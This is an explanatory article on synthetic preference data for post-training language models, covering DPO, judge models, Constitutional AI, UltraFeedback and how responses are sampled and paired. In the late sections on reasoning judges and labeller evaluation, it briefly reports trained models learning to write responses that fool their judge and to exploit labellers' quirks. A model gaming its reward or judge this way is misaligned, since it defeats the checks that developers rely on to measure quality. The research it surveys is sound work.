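# Synthetic Preference Data: Judge Models, Constructed Pairs and Tools Such as Distilabel

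## Preference data and why models now write and label them

Synthetic preference data is training data for language models in which another model, rather than a person, wrote the responses, judged which of two was better, or did both. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, after which it can continue a passage but will not reliably answer a question. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, and comparisons between better and worse responses are one of the main kinds of data used at this stage. People supplied these comparisons until about 2022, but language models now supply most of them for open models with published training recipes.

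The unit of such data is the preference pair: a prompt with two responses, the better one labelled chosen and the worse one rejected. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual page for a widely used piece of training software, gives about the shortest pair possible:

| Field | Text |
|---|---|
| prompt | The sky is |
| chosen | blue. |
| rejected | green. |

Real pairs have the same three fields but far more text. The prompt might ask for a Python function, with a page of working code as the chosen response and a page of code containing a bug as the rejected one. The pair records only which response was preferred, not why it was preferred or by how much.

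### From imitation to comparison

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to reproduce the responses. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a response, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives to $y$ after $x$. SFT minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

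the negative log-probability of the good response, averaged over the dataset. A response is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), so its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given what came before. The good responses can come from anywhere. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, simply take the chosen half of each preference pair.

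A model trained to imitate human writing also learns the poor writing in its examples, and it may make up facts where it is unsure, as OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* pointed out in 2020. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also gives no direct signal about what to avoid. Good examples are hard to get because many people who can tell which of two summaries is better could not write an excellent one.

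Learning from comparisons needs some assumption that links "A beat B" to quality. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every response has a hidden numerical reward $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards split the vote evenly. A gap of 1 gives the better response 73% of the votes, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Only the gap counts: add 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt and no prediction changes. The model also assumes a single scale of quality for everyone, so if half the public likes short answers and half likes long ones, Bradley–Terry can only record the two as about equally good.

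A reward model is a neural network that estimates $r$. Developers often build one from the SFT model by adding a final layer that outputs a single number, and train it to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the winning (chosen) response and $y_l$ the losing one. Then, in reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the language model towards higher scores while penalising it for drifting from the SFT model. The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on. When OpenAI's researchers optimised their summarisation model too heavily against its reward model, their labellers judged the summaries to be getting worse.

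Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) consists of SFT, reward modeling and reinforcement learning. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces RLHF's roots to economics, philosophy, optimal control and machine learning.

### Direct preference optimization

The full procedure takes a lot of computation because it keeps several models running and generates new text throughout training. OpenAI reported that the reinforcement learning for its 6.7-billion-parameter summariser took about 320 GPU-days. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to train on the same pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

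Their argument starts from the fact that the reinforcement learning problem has an exact solution. For a reward $r$ and a drift penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible model is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

In words: take the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, multiply the probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could possibly write, and working it out is hopelessly expensive. But the equation can be turned round to give the reward in terms of the model:

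$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi_r(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The awkward term, the one with $Z(x)$, depends on the prompt alone. It is the same for both responses in a pair, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO). Write $\rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the log-ratio of a response: the logarithm of its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the starting model. Then

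$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big].$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the preference pairs; $x$, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response; $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training; and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the reference model, is normally a frozen copy of that model from before DPO began. A log-ratio is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if less likely. The quantity inside $\sigma$ is the margin. A higher $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference. Hugging Face's software sets $\beta$ to 0.1 by default, and the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) uses the same value in a recipe with over 100,000 pairs.

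For each pair, the update pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, however, so the chosen response can still end up less likely than it was before training. The push is largest when the model's ranking disagrees with the label, and it fades towards zero once the chosen response is ahead by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate. But if the label is wrong, a model that ranks the two responses correctly gets the large push, in the wrong direction. Hugging Face's software includes a variant of the loss that assumes a fixed share of labels are flipped, typically 10%, but the standard loss treats every label as correct.

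### One update in numbers

Suppose that after "The sky is" a toy model can produce only "blue", with probability 0.20, "green", with probability 0.05, or some other ending, with probability 0.75. It stores one adjustable score for each ending and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Before the first training step, the model is identical to its reference copy, so both log-ratios and the margin are zero, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = \log 2 \approx 0.693$.

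With $\beta = 0.1$, this pair pushes the score for "blue" up and the score for "green" down, each with strength $0.1 \times \sigma(0) = 0.05$. With a step size of 4, which would be very large for a real model but is convenient here, each score moves by 0.2.

| | Before | After one step |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "blue" (chosen) | 0.200 | 0.236 |
| Probability of "green" (rejected) | 0.050 | 0.040 |
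| Log-ratio, chosen | 0 | 0.165 |
| Log-ratio, rejected | 0 | −0.235 |
| Margin (0.1 × the difference) | 0 | 0.040 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.673 |

The chosen response became more likely in this example, but the loss can also fall when the chosen response becomes less likely. Suppose a longer pair starts with log-probabilities of −120 for the chosen response and −110 for the rejected one, and training takes them to −125 and −135. The log-ratios are −5 and −25, so the margin is 0.1 × 20 = 2 and the loss is 0.127, less than a fifth of its starting value. But the model is now about 150 times less likely to write the chosen response. According to Lambert, DPO tends to lower both probabilities in practice, the rejected one more than the chosen one. The lost probability has to go to responses outside the pair, and how much harm that does is not well understood.

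### When people did the labelling

The loss does not depend on who chose the preferred response, and for the first few years contractors chose it. OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project hired about 80 people through outside vendors and paid them by the hour, so that nobody gained by rushing. The researchers trained each new labeller, answered questions in a shared chat room, held video calls, and kept checking the labellers' choices against their own. OpenAI used much the same process with about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

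A human comparison costs a dollar or more, while one from a model costs less than a cent, according to Lambert's 2026 figures. Human labelling also takes time, because every change to the instructions means another round of labelling before anyone can train on the result.

Even careful labellers disagree. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the paper on the summarisation project, reports that two labellers picked the same winner 72% of the time, where coin-flipping would give 50%. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. The InstructGPT figure was 72.6%. If two labellers each pick the better response independently with probability $p$, they agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, so 72.6% agreement means that $p$ is about 0.84. On that assumption, about one label in six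 goes against the response that the same labellers would usually prefer, and more do if some comparisons are much harder than others. In the summarisation project, taking the majority of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the extra labels add to the cost.

Collecting many labels averages out random disagreement between labellers, but not the biases they share. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes an earlier project that needed 60,000 labels for summarisation. The labellers favoured summaries that copied whole sentences from the source, so the model learned to copy. The 2020 labellers liked longer summaries, and the models drifted to the maximum length allowed. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while synthetic data has little noise and more bias. OpenAI's two cases suggest that human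 data can be more biased than this rule implies.

### How the labels moved to models

In December 2022 the AI company Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model uses a written principle to pick the better of two responses. The paper also introduced the name reinforcement learning from AI feedback. UltraFeedback, the first prominent open dataset of this kind, followed in 2023 with ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4, and that October Zephyr, an open chat model, set off the wide use of DPO. Developers turned to models partly because they were cheaper and faster than human annotators. Models had always had those advantages, but Lambert says in *Lecture 7* that synthetic data worked in post-training only once models of GPT-4's class existed. Earlier models, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, were too unreliable for supervision.

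Since then, synthetic pairs have become standard in open post-training recipes. Tülu 3, from the non-profit institute Ai2, extended the UltraFeedback method in November 2024. In 2025, Hugging Face's SmolLM3 and Ai2's Olmo 3 both relied on model-written pairs. The datasets have also grown. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports 61,135 pairs for UltraFeedback and 259,922 for Dolci-Instruct-DPO, one of the datasets released with Olmo 3.

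This history covers only what developers have published. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) notes that most leading commercial developers do not disclose their preference pairs, and Lambert reports that such companies still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage. Hand labelling also continues in open work. The Index SLM team scored its writing pairs with a reward model but built and annotated its instruction-following pairs by hand.

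### Two ways to get a label without a person

One way is to have a model, called a judge model, judge existing responses. For Tülu 3, several models answered each prompt, and OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the answers. A high-rated answer became the chosen response, and a lower-rated one became the rejected response. A reward model can do the same job because it also scores finished text.

The other way is to produce the two responses so that their order is known beforehand. The simplest version relies on model size. In the example that the slides in RLHF Book's *From research to practice* set beside the Tülu 3 recipe, the chosen response comes from a model with 3 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model half that size, and nobody reads either response. *Olmo 3* (2025) uses a much larger gap for its reasoning model, pairing responses from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B with responses from the 0.6-billion-parameter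 Qwen3 model on 200,000 prompts.

A judge model reads the responses but can still misjudge them, perhaps by favouring the longer one. A constructed label is assigned without comparing the responses, so it is wrong whenever the weaker model happens to give the better answer. Which error does more damage depends on the gap between the responses and on the judge, and developers need not use one method for everything. The Olmo 3 team used only pairs labelled by model size for its reasoning model, partly because there were too few open reasoning models to fill a varied pool for a judge to choose from. For its ordinary chat model, it combined these pairs with judged ones and found that each added something the other lacked.

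Judge models are also used to score finished models, a task easily confused with labelling. Banerjee and colleagues use Qwen3-32B to label their training pairs and a different model, gpt-oss-20b, to compare the trained models' responses with reference answers. Mistakes in scoring distort the evaluation, while the model learns from mistakes in labelling. If the same judge did both, a model that had learned the judge's quirks would score highly for them. This problem also arose with human labellers, before AI judges were used. OpenAI's researchers hired the data company Scale AI to label their early comparisons, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) calls it "perilous" to evaluate the resulting model with the same people, because training rewards the model for exploiting the oddities of their labelling.

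## How a judge model scores and compares responses

*The Fellowship of the LLMs* (Arif, Farid and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical prompt for a judge model. It contains a user's question and two responses, labelled A and B, with instructions to weigh their helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore their order and length. The judge writes a short explanation and then a single letter: A, B, or C for a tie. A program finds the letter and copies the winner into the chosen field and the loser into the rejected field.

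In Hugging Face's *Build AI Feedback (AIF) datasets for LLM alignment with distilabel* (2023), GPT-4 reads one response at a time and scores it from 0 to 4, in whole numbers, on correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and helpfulness. Each score is enclosed in tags so that one line of code can extract it, and the full output is 43 tokens long. Someone still has to decide how to combine the five scores into one. The prompt defines higher scores as better on every aspect, so a plain average would reward verbosity as much as correctness.

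Once each response has a single score, a rule turns the scores into pairs. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a Japanese family of models, describes a simple rule. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored several candidates for each prompt. The highest-scoring candidate became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response, with ties broken at random. The developers then dropped every pair in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to limit how well length predicted which response was chosen.

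### Choosing, scoring alone and scoring together

Arif and colleagues tested six judges on AlpacaEval, a set of responses that people had already compared. Each judge worked in three formats: picking the best response, scoring each response in a separate conversation, and scoring all of them in one conversation. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the human labels. A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

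| Judge | Picks the best | Scores each alone, out of 10 | Scores all together, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.265 | 0.181 | 0.240 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.305 | 0.214 | 0.333 |
| GPT-4o | 0.372 | 0.249 | 0.382 |

Scoring responses one at a time came last for all six judges. Arif and colleagues think the judge has to set its scale afresh for each response, so a 7 in one conversation may not mean the same as a 7 in the next.

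Ties are probably part of the problem too. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had judges score responses from 1 to 9. GPT-4o gave both responses the same score in 17% of cases, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so in 35%. A tie yields no label. But a language model computes a probability for every possible score before it writes one. Suppose a judge puts 60% on 7 and 40% on 8 for one response, and 60% on 7 and 40% on 6 for another. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the means are 7.4 and 6.6, so comparing the means breaks the tie.

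On RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts with a known better response, using the mean score instead of the most likely one raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%. The mean did better in 92 of the 120 cases Wang and colleagues tried across different judges and settings. It also changed the best format for Llama-3.1-8B, which reached 79.3% when scoring each response alone but at most 74.2% when choosing directly between two. GPT-4o still did best when choosing directly (90.5%). Wang and colleagues suggest that only a strong judge can make good use of the second response. Taking the mean requires access to token probabilities, which not every commercial model provides.

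A forced choice produces a winner even when the responses are equally good. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's separate scores for two sets of responses differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 on average. It still picked winners when it saw the responses side by side, but where the scores were nearly equal, it often picked a different one on another run. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues gave the worse responses irrelevant features that judges like. This flipped about 35% of side-by-side choices but only 9% of separate scores. Comparing responses side by side seems to make a judge more sensitive to small differences, including irrelevant ones.

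The formats also differ in how many calls to the judge they need. Four responses make six pairs, so comparing every pair in both orders takes twelve calls. Scoring each response alone takes four calls, and putting all four into one prompt takes one. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rank a whole list of responses, it agreed with human labels on 86.8% of the pairs in MT-Bench, a set of human comparisons, compared with 83.2% when it scored each response separately. However, the order of the responses affected the outcome most when the judge ranked a whole list directly.

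### Constitutional AI: a label made of probabilities

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) was the first large project to take its labels from a model. It used the direct choice and read the answer from the judge's probabilities. The team wanted an assistant that would refuse harmful requests and explain why, without paying people to label harmful responses. They had 182,831 prompts designed to draw out bad behaviour, of which people had written 42,496 and a language model the rest. After a first round of fine-tuning, an assistant wrote two responses to each prompt.

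The judge, which Bai and colleagues call the feedback model, was usually a pretrained model that had not been trained as an assistant. Its prompt contained, in order, a few worked examples of the labelling task, the conversation, one principle, the two responses as options (A) and (B), and the words "The answer is:". Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison. Under one of them, the judge had to choose the less harmful response, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say.

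The judge did not have to write anything. Bai and colleagues read off the probability that the model gave to each option as the next piece of text and rescaled the two so that they added up to one:

$$q = \frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{A}) + P(\text{B})}.$$

If the model gives (A) a probability of 0.48 and (B) 0.12, with the remaining 0.40 spread over other continuations, then $q$ is 0.80. This number is a soft label, whereas a hard label would record only that A won.

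A reward model can train on $q$ directly. Write $d$ for the reward of A minus the reward of B. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[q \log \sigma(d) + (1-q)\log \sigma(-d)\big],$$

which is smallest when $\sigma(d) = q$, that is, when the reward model is exactly as sure as the judge was. Setting $q$ to 1 gives back the ordinary loss. The same formula works for DPO, with the margin in place of $d$, but the usual three-field preference pair has nowhere to store $q$, so most DPO datasets lose it.

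Bai and colleagues report that soft labels gave "much better results than hard labels". They suspect this is because the judge was well calibrated. When it was 80% confident in a comparison, it was right about 80% of the time. They also found that drawing from 16 principles made the reward model more robust than using one principle throughout, though they describe this as a qualitative impression and give no figure.

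Bai and colleagues tried a second version in which the judge, now a model trained to be helpful, reasoned step by step before answering. The reasoning usually ended by naming an option, so the probabilities that followed were close to 0 or 1 and were no longer a good measure of the judge's confidence. Models trained on these labels drifted towards extreme responses. They therefore limited every label to between 40% and 60%, so that 0.99 became 0.60, which worked better than a range of 20% to 80%. This fix is crude because it gives almost every confident verdict the same weight, but it limits the influence of any one label.

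The judge supplied only the harmlessness labels. Bai and colleagues combined them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture and used that model for reinforcement learning. When they trained the assistant for too long, it became harsh with users or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

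### Judging both orders

A judge's answer can change when the responses swap places. The standard remedy is to run the judge once in each order and average the results. Suppose a judge gives response A a probability of 0.80 when A comes first and 0.50 when A comes second. The averaged label is 0.65. If coming first adds 0.15 to a response's probability and coming second subtracts 0.15, then 0.65 is the probability the judge would give without position bias. Real biases need not be symmetrical. Averaging the log-odds instead is just as reasonable and gives 0.67.

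A hard label turns 0.65 into a plain win for A. The table compares what a reward model learns from each.

| | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|
| Target probability that A is better | 0.65 | 1 |
| Reward gap at which the loss is smallest | 0.62 | none: a wider gap always lowers the loss |
| Strength of the first push, from equal rewards | 0.15 | 0.50 |

A second pair with an averaged label of 0.98 would get the same hard label and the same first push of 0.50, although the judge was nearly certain about it. With soft labels, its first push would be 0.48, more than three times that of the 0.65 pair. Averaging also hides how much the judgment depended on order. A judge that gave A 0.65 in both orders would produce the same label as the one that gave it 0.80 in one order and 0.50 in the other, so a developer who wants to remove order-sensitive pairs has to keep both numbers.

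Averaging a judge's probabilities across both orders before picking a winner can give a different result from picking a winner in each order. If the judge gives A a 0.80 probability of being better in one order and 0.40 in the other, the two verdicts are a tie, but the average is 0.60 and A wins. Wang and colleagues tried both methods with Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench, and accuracy was 56.7% when they took the verdicts first and 73.1% when they averaged first. So when position flipped the verdict, the judge was usually more confident in the order in which it was right.

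### UltraFeedback: four responses in one prompt

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) set out to give open models the kind of preference data that only large companies had. They collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. They used all the training questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats misconceptions, and FalseQA, which tests whether it accepts false premises. They took 20,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT, and 10,000 from each of two sets of model-written instructions. The rest came from FLAN, a large collection of language tasks.

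Seventeen models generated the responses. Three were commercial (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's Bard), and the others were open models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Four models, drawn at random, answered each prompt, which gave 255,864 responses. Cui and colleagues included several sizes of the same model family so that the same style would appear at several levels of quality. If one style always came with good answers, a model trained on the data could learn the style and ignore the quality. To add variety, they also gave each generator a randomly chosen instruction, such as to be honest about its uncertainty or especially helpful.

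GPT-4 then rated every response from 1 to 5 on four aspects: instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To make the ratings more consistent, Cui and colleagues asked about each aspect separately, described what each score meant, put all four responses in the same prompt so that GPT-4 could compare them, and required a written reason for every rating. For instruction-following, a 1 meant the response was irrelevant, a 3 meant it met either the goal or the restrictions but neglected the other, and a 5 meant it complied fully.

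In an example from Cui and colleagues, a user asks when it is best to take vitamin D supplements. For instruction-following, GPT-4 gave Falcon-40B's short answer a 3 because it lacked detail. It gave its own answer a 4 for a similar reason, and longer answers from LLaMA2-70B-Chat and UltraLM-13B a 5 each. GPT-4 therefore scored its own answer below those of two weaker models, and it rated the longer answers higher although the user had asked only for the general consensus.

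GPT-4 was supposed to write its reasons before its scores, so that the reasons could inform the scores. But in the printed example, most of the scores appear above their reasons. If GPT-4 wrote them in that order, those reasons justified scores it had already chosen, since a language model cannot change what it has written.

A response's final score was the average of its four ratings. The four responses to each prompt form six pairs, so the prompts could have yielded up to 383,802 pairs. Cui and colleagues count 340,025, and ties probably account for most of the difference. A version for DPO keeps one pair per prompt and has 61,135 pairs.

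GPT-4 also wrote a critique of each response in a separate prompt and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10, though some of these scores later proved faulty. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the averaged ratings and another on the overall scores, adding the same human datasets to both. The first predicted human preferences correctly 71.0% of the time on average and the second 69.9%, with most of the gap coming from a single test set. They credit the improvement to both rating aspects separately and rating responses in a shared prompt. The experiment does not isolate the effect of either, because GPT-4 gave the overall scores one response at a time.

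### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric is a written statement of what the judge should look for, such as Cui and colleagues' descriptions of what each score means. The two main forms are descriptions of the levels of a scale, as in UltraFeedback, and lists of criteria. In *PReMISE* (2026), the judge receives a numbered list of criteria and two responses, and gives one overall verdict, A or B. It decides how much weight to give each criterion in each case. Another prompt is used beforehand to check whether a criterion is relevant, since a rule about citing sources, for example, doesn't apply to a request for a limerick.

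A rubric makes the standard visible and easy to edit, but applying it still takes judgement, and the rubric can introduce its own bias. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that judges favour some scores because of their position in the list of levels. Of six judges, gpt-oss-120b showed the weakest effect and Google's Gemma-3-27B the strongest. Order therefore matters even when a judge rates one response at a time, because it is still choosing from a list of scores.

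People or a model can write the rubric, or a model can infer the criteria from existing preference pairs. *Open Rubric System* (2026) warns that inferred criteria can carry over faults in those pairs. For instance, if the chosen responses happened to be longer, "gives ample detail" may become a criterion. The system it proposes writes a new rubric for each pair from the differences between the two responses, without using any label.

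### Reasoning before the verdict

Most judge prompts ask for an explanation before the answer. Wang and colleagues found that short explanations often made judges less accurate. With GPT-4o and three small open judges, scoring without an explanation was more accurate in 30 of 40 cases when they used the mean score. The cause seems to be a problem that Bai and colleagues also encountered. Once a judge has written, for example, that a response is accurate but thin, it puts nearly all its probability on one score, which removes the information in the spread. On RewardBench, the spread of GPT-4o's scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one.

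Small judges that chose directly between two responses were an exception. When Prometheus-2-7B, an open model built for judging, had to answer immediately, its MT-Bench score fell from 75.4% to 33.4%.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compares small Qwen3 models, which are trained to reason at length, with and without that reasoning turned on. Reasoning added about 10 percentage points of accuracy on RewardBench and took less than twice the computation. Putting worked examples in the prompt improved accuracy less and took more than eight times the computation.

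The effect of reasoning on a judge's accuracy differs greatly between subjects. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, tested Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters with and without reasoning on three benchmarks. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding, where a judge has to check the steps to know which response is right. On safety and factual knowledge it added little and sometimes lowered accuracy, in some cases because the reasoning introduced irrelevant considerations. Zhang and colleagues propose a router that sends a pair to the reasoning mode only when the benefit is likely to justify the extra computation. For a mixed preference dataset, a simple approximation would be to turn reasoning on for the mathematics and code prompts and leave it off elsewhere.

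Reasoning can also make a judge more consistent with itself. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) checks whether the response that gets the higher score when each is scored separately also wins when the judge compares the two directly. Removing the explanation generally made the scores and comparisons disagree more often on easy items. On hard items, the weaker judges often became much less consistent without it, while a few of the best held steady or improved slightly.

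Benchmarks like these may understate the value of reasoning. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated gpt-oss-120b as the standard of correctness and trained small Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores, some with reasoning and some without. The judges without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b nearly as well as the reasoning judges did. Liu and colleagues then used both kinds of judge to supply rewards in reinforcement learning. Models trained against a judge without reasoning earned rising scores from that judge, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b began to fall. Models trained against a reasoning judge also scored very well with gpt-oss-120b, though partly by learning to write responses that fool judges. Giving the judges without reasoning rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b did not close the gap.

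That experiment is a harder test of a judge than labelling a dataset, because in reinforcement learning the model has hundreds of rounds to find the judge's weak points. In an ordinary DPO dataset, the judge labels a fixed set of responses once, and they were not written to exploit it. The judges' hidden differences therefore probably matter less in DPO labelling, though none of these studies measured how much less.

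### Votes, juries and debates

Judging in both orders addresses position bias. The simplest remedy for verdicts that change from run to run is to query the judge many times. Banerjee and colleagues collected 32 judgments of every pair from Qwen3-32B, shuffling the order of the responses each time, and took the majority. On average, 91.9% of the votes on a helpfulness pair agreed with the majority, as did 88.1% on a summarisation pair.

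Taking more votes makes a label more stable but does not make the judge more certain. If a judge picks A 65% of the time, the majority of 32 votes goes to A about 94% of the time, so the hard label will rarely change if the developer repeats the procedure. The share of votes preserves the judge's 65 to 35 split and can serve as a soft label, which is useful with commercial models whose token probabilities are unavailable. As with human labellers, extra votes do not correct consistent mistakes.

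Different judges may make different mistakes, so a majority vote can be more accurate than a single judge. If three judges are each right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is still right 75% of the time, at three times the cost of one judge. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026), which covers questions about European financial regulation, describes a stricter rule than majority vote. Three judges scored two answers to each of 2,134 questions on accuracy, completeness, coherence and quality of citations. A pair entered the dataset only if all three judges favoured the same answer and at least one scored it 1.5 points or more above the other. The judges were unanimous on 858 questions, or 40%, compared with the 25% expected if each judge chose at random. Of these, 359 pairs also met the score condition.

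Arif and colleagues compared a single judge with a jury and with a debate. For the jury, they tried every combination of two to six of their six models, and each member scored the responses. For the debate, three copies of one model played a psychologist, a critic and a member of the general public, discussed the scores and then voted. The table shows agreement with human labels on three test sets, again as Cohen's kappa.

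| | FairEval | PandaLM | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0.327 | 0.688 | 0.410 |
| Best single judge | 0.389 | 0.688 | 0.410 |
| Best jury for that test set | 0.428 | 0.673 | 0.429 |
| GPT-4o debate | 0.404 | 0.654 | 0.402 |

The juries look slightly better on two of the three test sets, but the comparison is biased in their favor. Six models make 57 possible juries, and the table shows only the best one for each test set, which a developer could not have known in advance. No jury did best on all three. The best on MT-Bench, Llama-3.1-70B with GPT-4o, scored only 0.273 on FairEval, below GPT-4o alone. FairEval has only 80 comparisons, so a few verdicts can change its scores considerably. Debate improved GPT-4o's results only on FairEval, and it never beat the best jury on any test set.

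Arif and colleagues chose GPT-4o as the single judge for their own dataset. It ranked first or close to first on two of the test sets, and it was cheaper and simpler to run than a jury or a debate. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the responses and Gemma-2-9B suggested revisions, so GPT-4o could not favour its own answers. It could still favour the longer response or the one it read first, so their conclusion that there would be "no bias in the evaluation" is too strong.

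## Which responses to sample and which two to pair

A judge can rank only the responses it receives. If all four responses to a prompt are excellent, a model can learn little from any pair of them, even if the judge ranks them perfectly. If the trained model would never write anything like either response in a pair, a correct label may barely change its behaviour. The usefulness of the data therefore depends heavily on which prompts the developer collects, which models answer them and which two answers go into each pair.

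### Where the prompts come from

Conversations with real users show what people ask of a chatbot. According to *Olmo 3*, about 30,000 of the 260,000 prompts behind its chat model's preference pairs came from WildChat, a public collection of such conversations. But users ask about some subjects far more than others. When the Olmo 3 team assembled 57,819 chat prompts for reinforcement learning, two characters from the same video game each appeared more than 1,200 times. The team limited each character to ten appearances in that set and capped WildChat at 35% of the prompts in its preference experiments.

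A developer can get prompts that exercise a particular skill by describing a person to a model and asking for a problem that person might pose. A beekeeper might need the volume of a honeycomb, and a bus scheduler a timetable without clashes. Changing the persona keeps the model from repeating the same problem. *Tülu 3* (2024) reports mixed success with such prompts. Adding preference pairs built on persona prompts for maths and code did not improve the maths or code scores and slightly lowered the average.

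A model can also write prompts without any instructions. Chat models receive conversations in a fixed format, with markers showing where each turn begins and ends. *Magpie* (2024) gives the model only the marker that opens the user's turn. The model is likely to continue with something a user would ask, such as "What material should I use to build a nest?" The developer then adds the markers that close the user's turn and open the assistant's, and the same model answers the question. Each new sample gives a new question, so the method needs no starting set of prompts. It does need direct control of the input format, which commercial services usually do not allow. Llama-3 models trained on Magpie data, including preference pairs, beat a 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.

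More prompts on a subject do not reliably make the trained model better at it. The Olmo 3 team compared different mixes of prompts and found that removing all the maths prompts left the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, almost unchanged (67.2 instead of 67.3). Devoting half the set to extra code prompts cut one programming score from 68.5 to 51.7 and raised another only from 17.0 to 18.0. The team's explanation is that the contrast between the two responses need not match the subject of the prompt. For example, two answers to a coding question may differ mainly in how well they explain the code. The team eventually drew up nine mixes by intuition and kept the one that scored best.

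### Who writes the responses

UltraFeedback used a large pool of models, so its responses vary widely in style and quality. Sampling one model several times is simpler. The model chooses each token at random according to its probabilities, so it answers the same prompt differently each time. These responses tend to be closer in quality, which makes them harder to rank, but they also have fewer irrelevant differences in style. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes how NVIDIA used both methods, with several models for variety and repeated samples from the best one for harder pairs.

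DPO can be more effective when the responses are on-policy, meaning that the developer sampled them from the same model that DPO will train. The rejected responses then contain mistakes that this model makes, and the chosen responses are ones it can already produce, so training only has to make them more common. If another model wrote a rejected response, the mistake in it may be one that the trained model never makes, and making that response even less likely has little effect on what the trained model writes.

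*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) adds a theoretical argument for sampling new responses as training goes on. In a simplified setting, each update on a large enough batch brings the model closer to the target. The model's next responses overlap more with the target model's, and the pairs become more informative.

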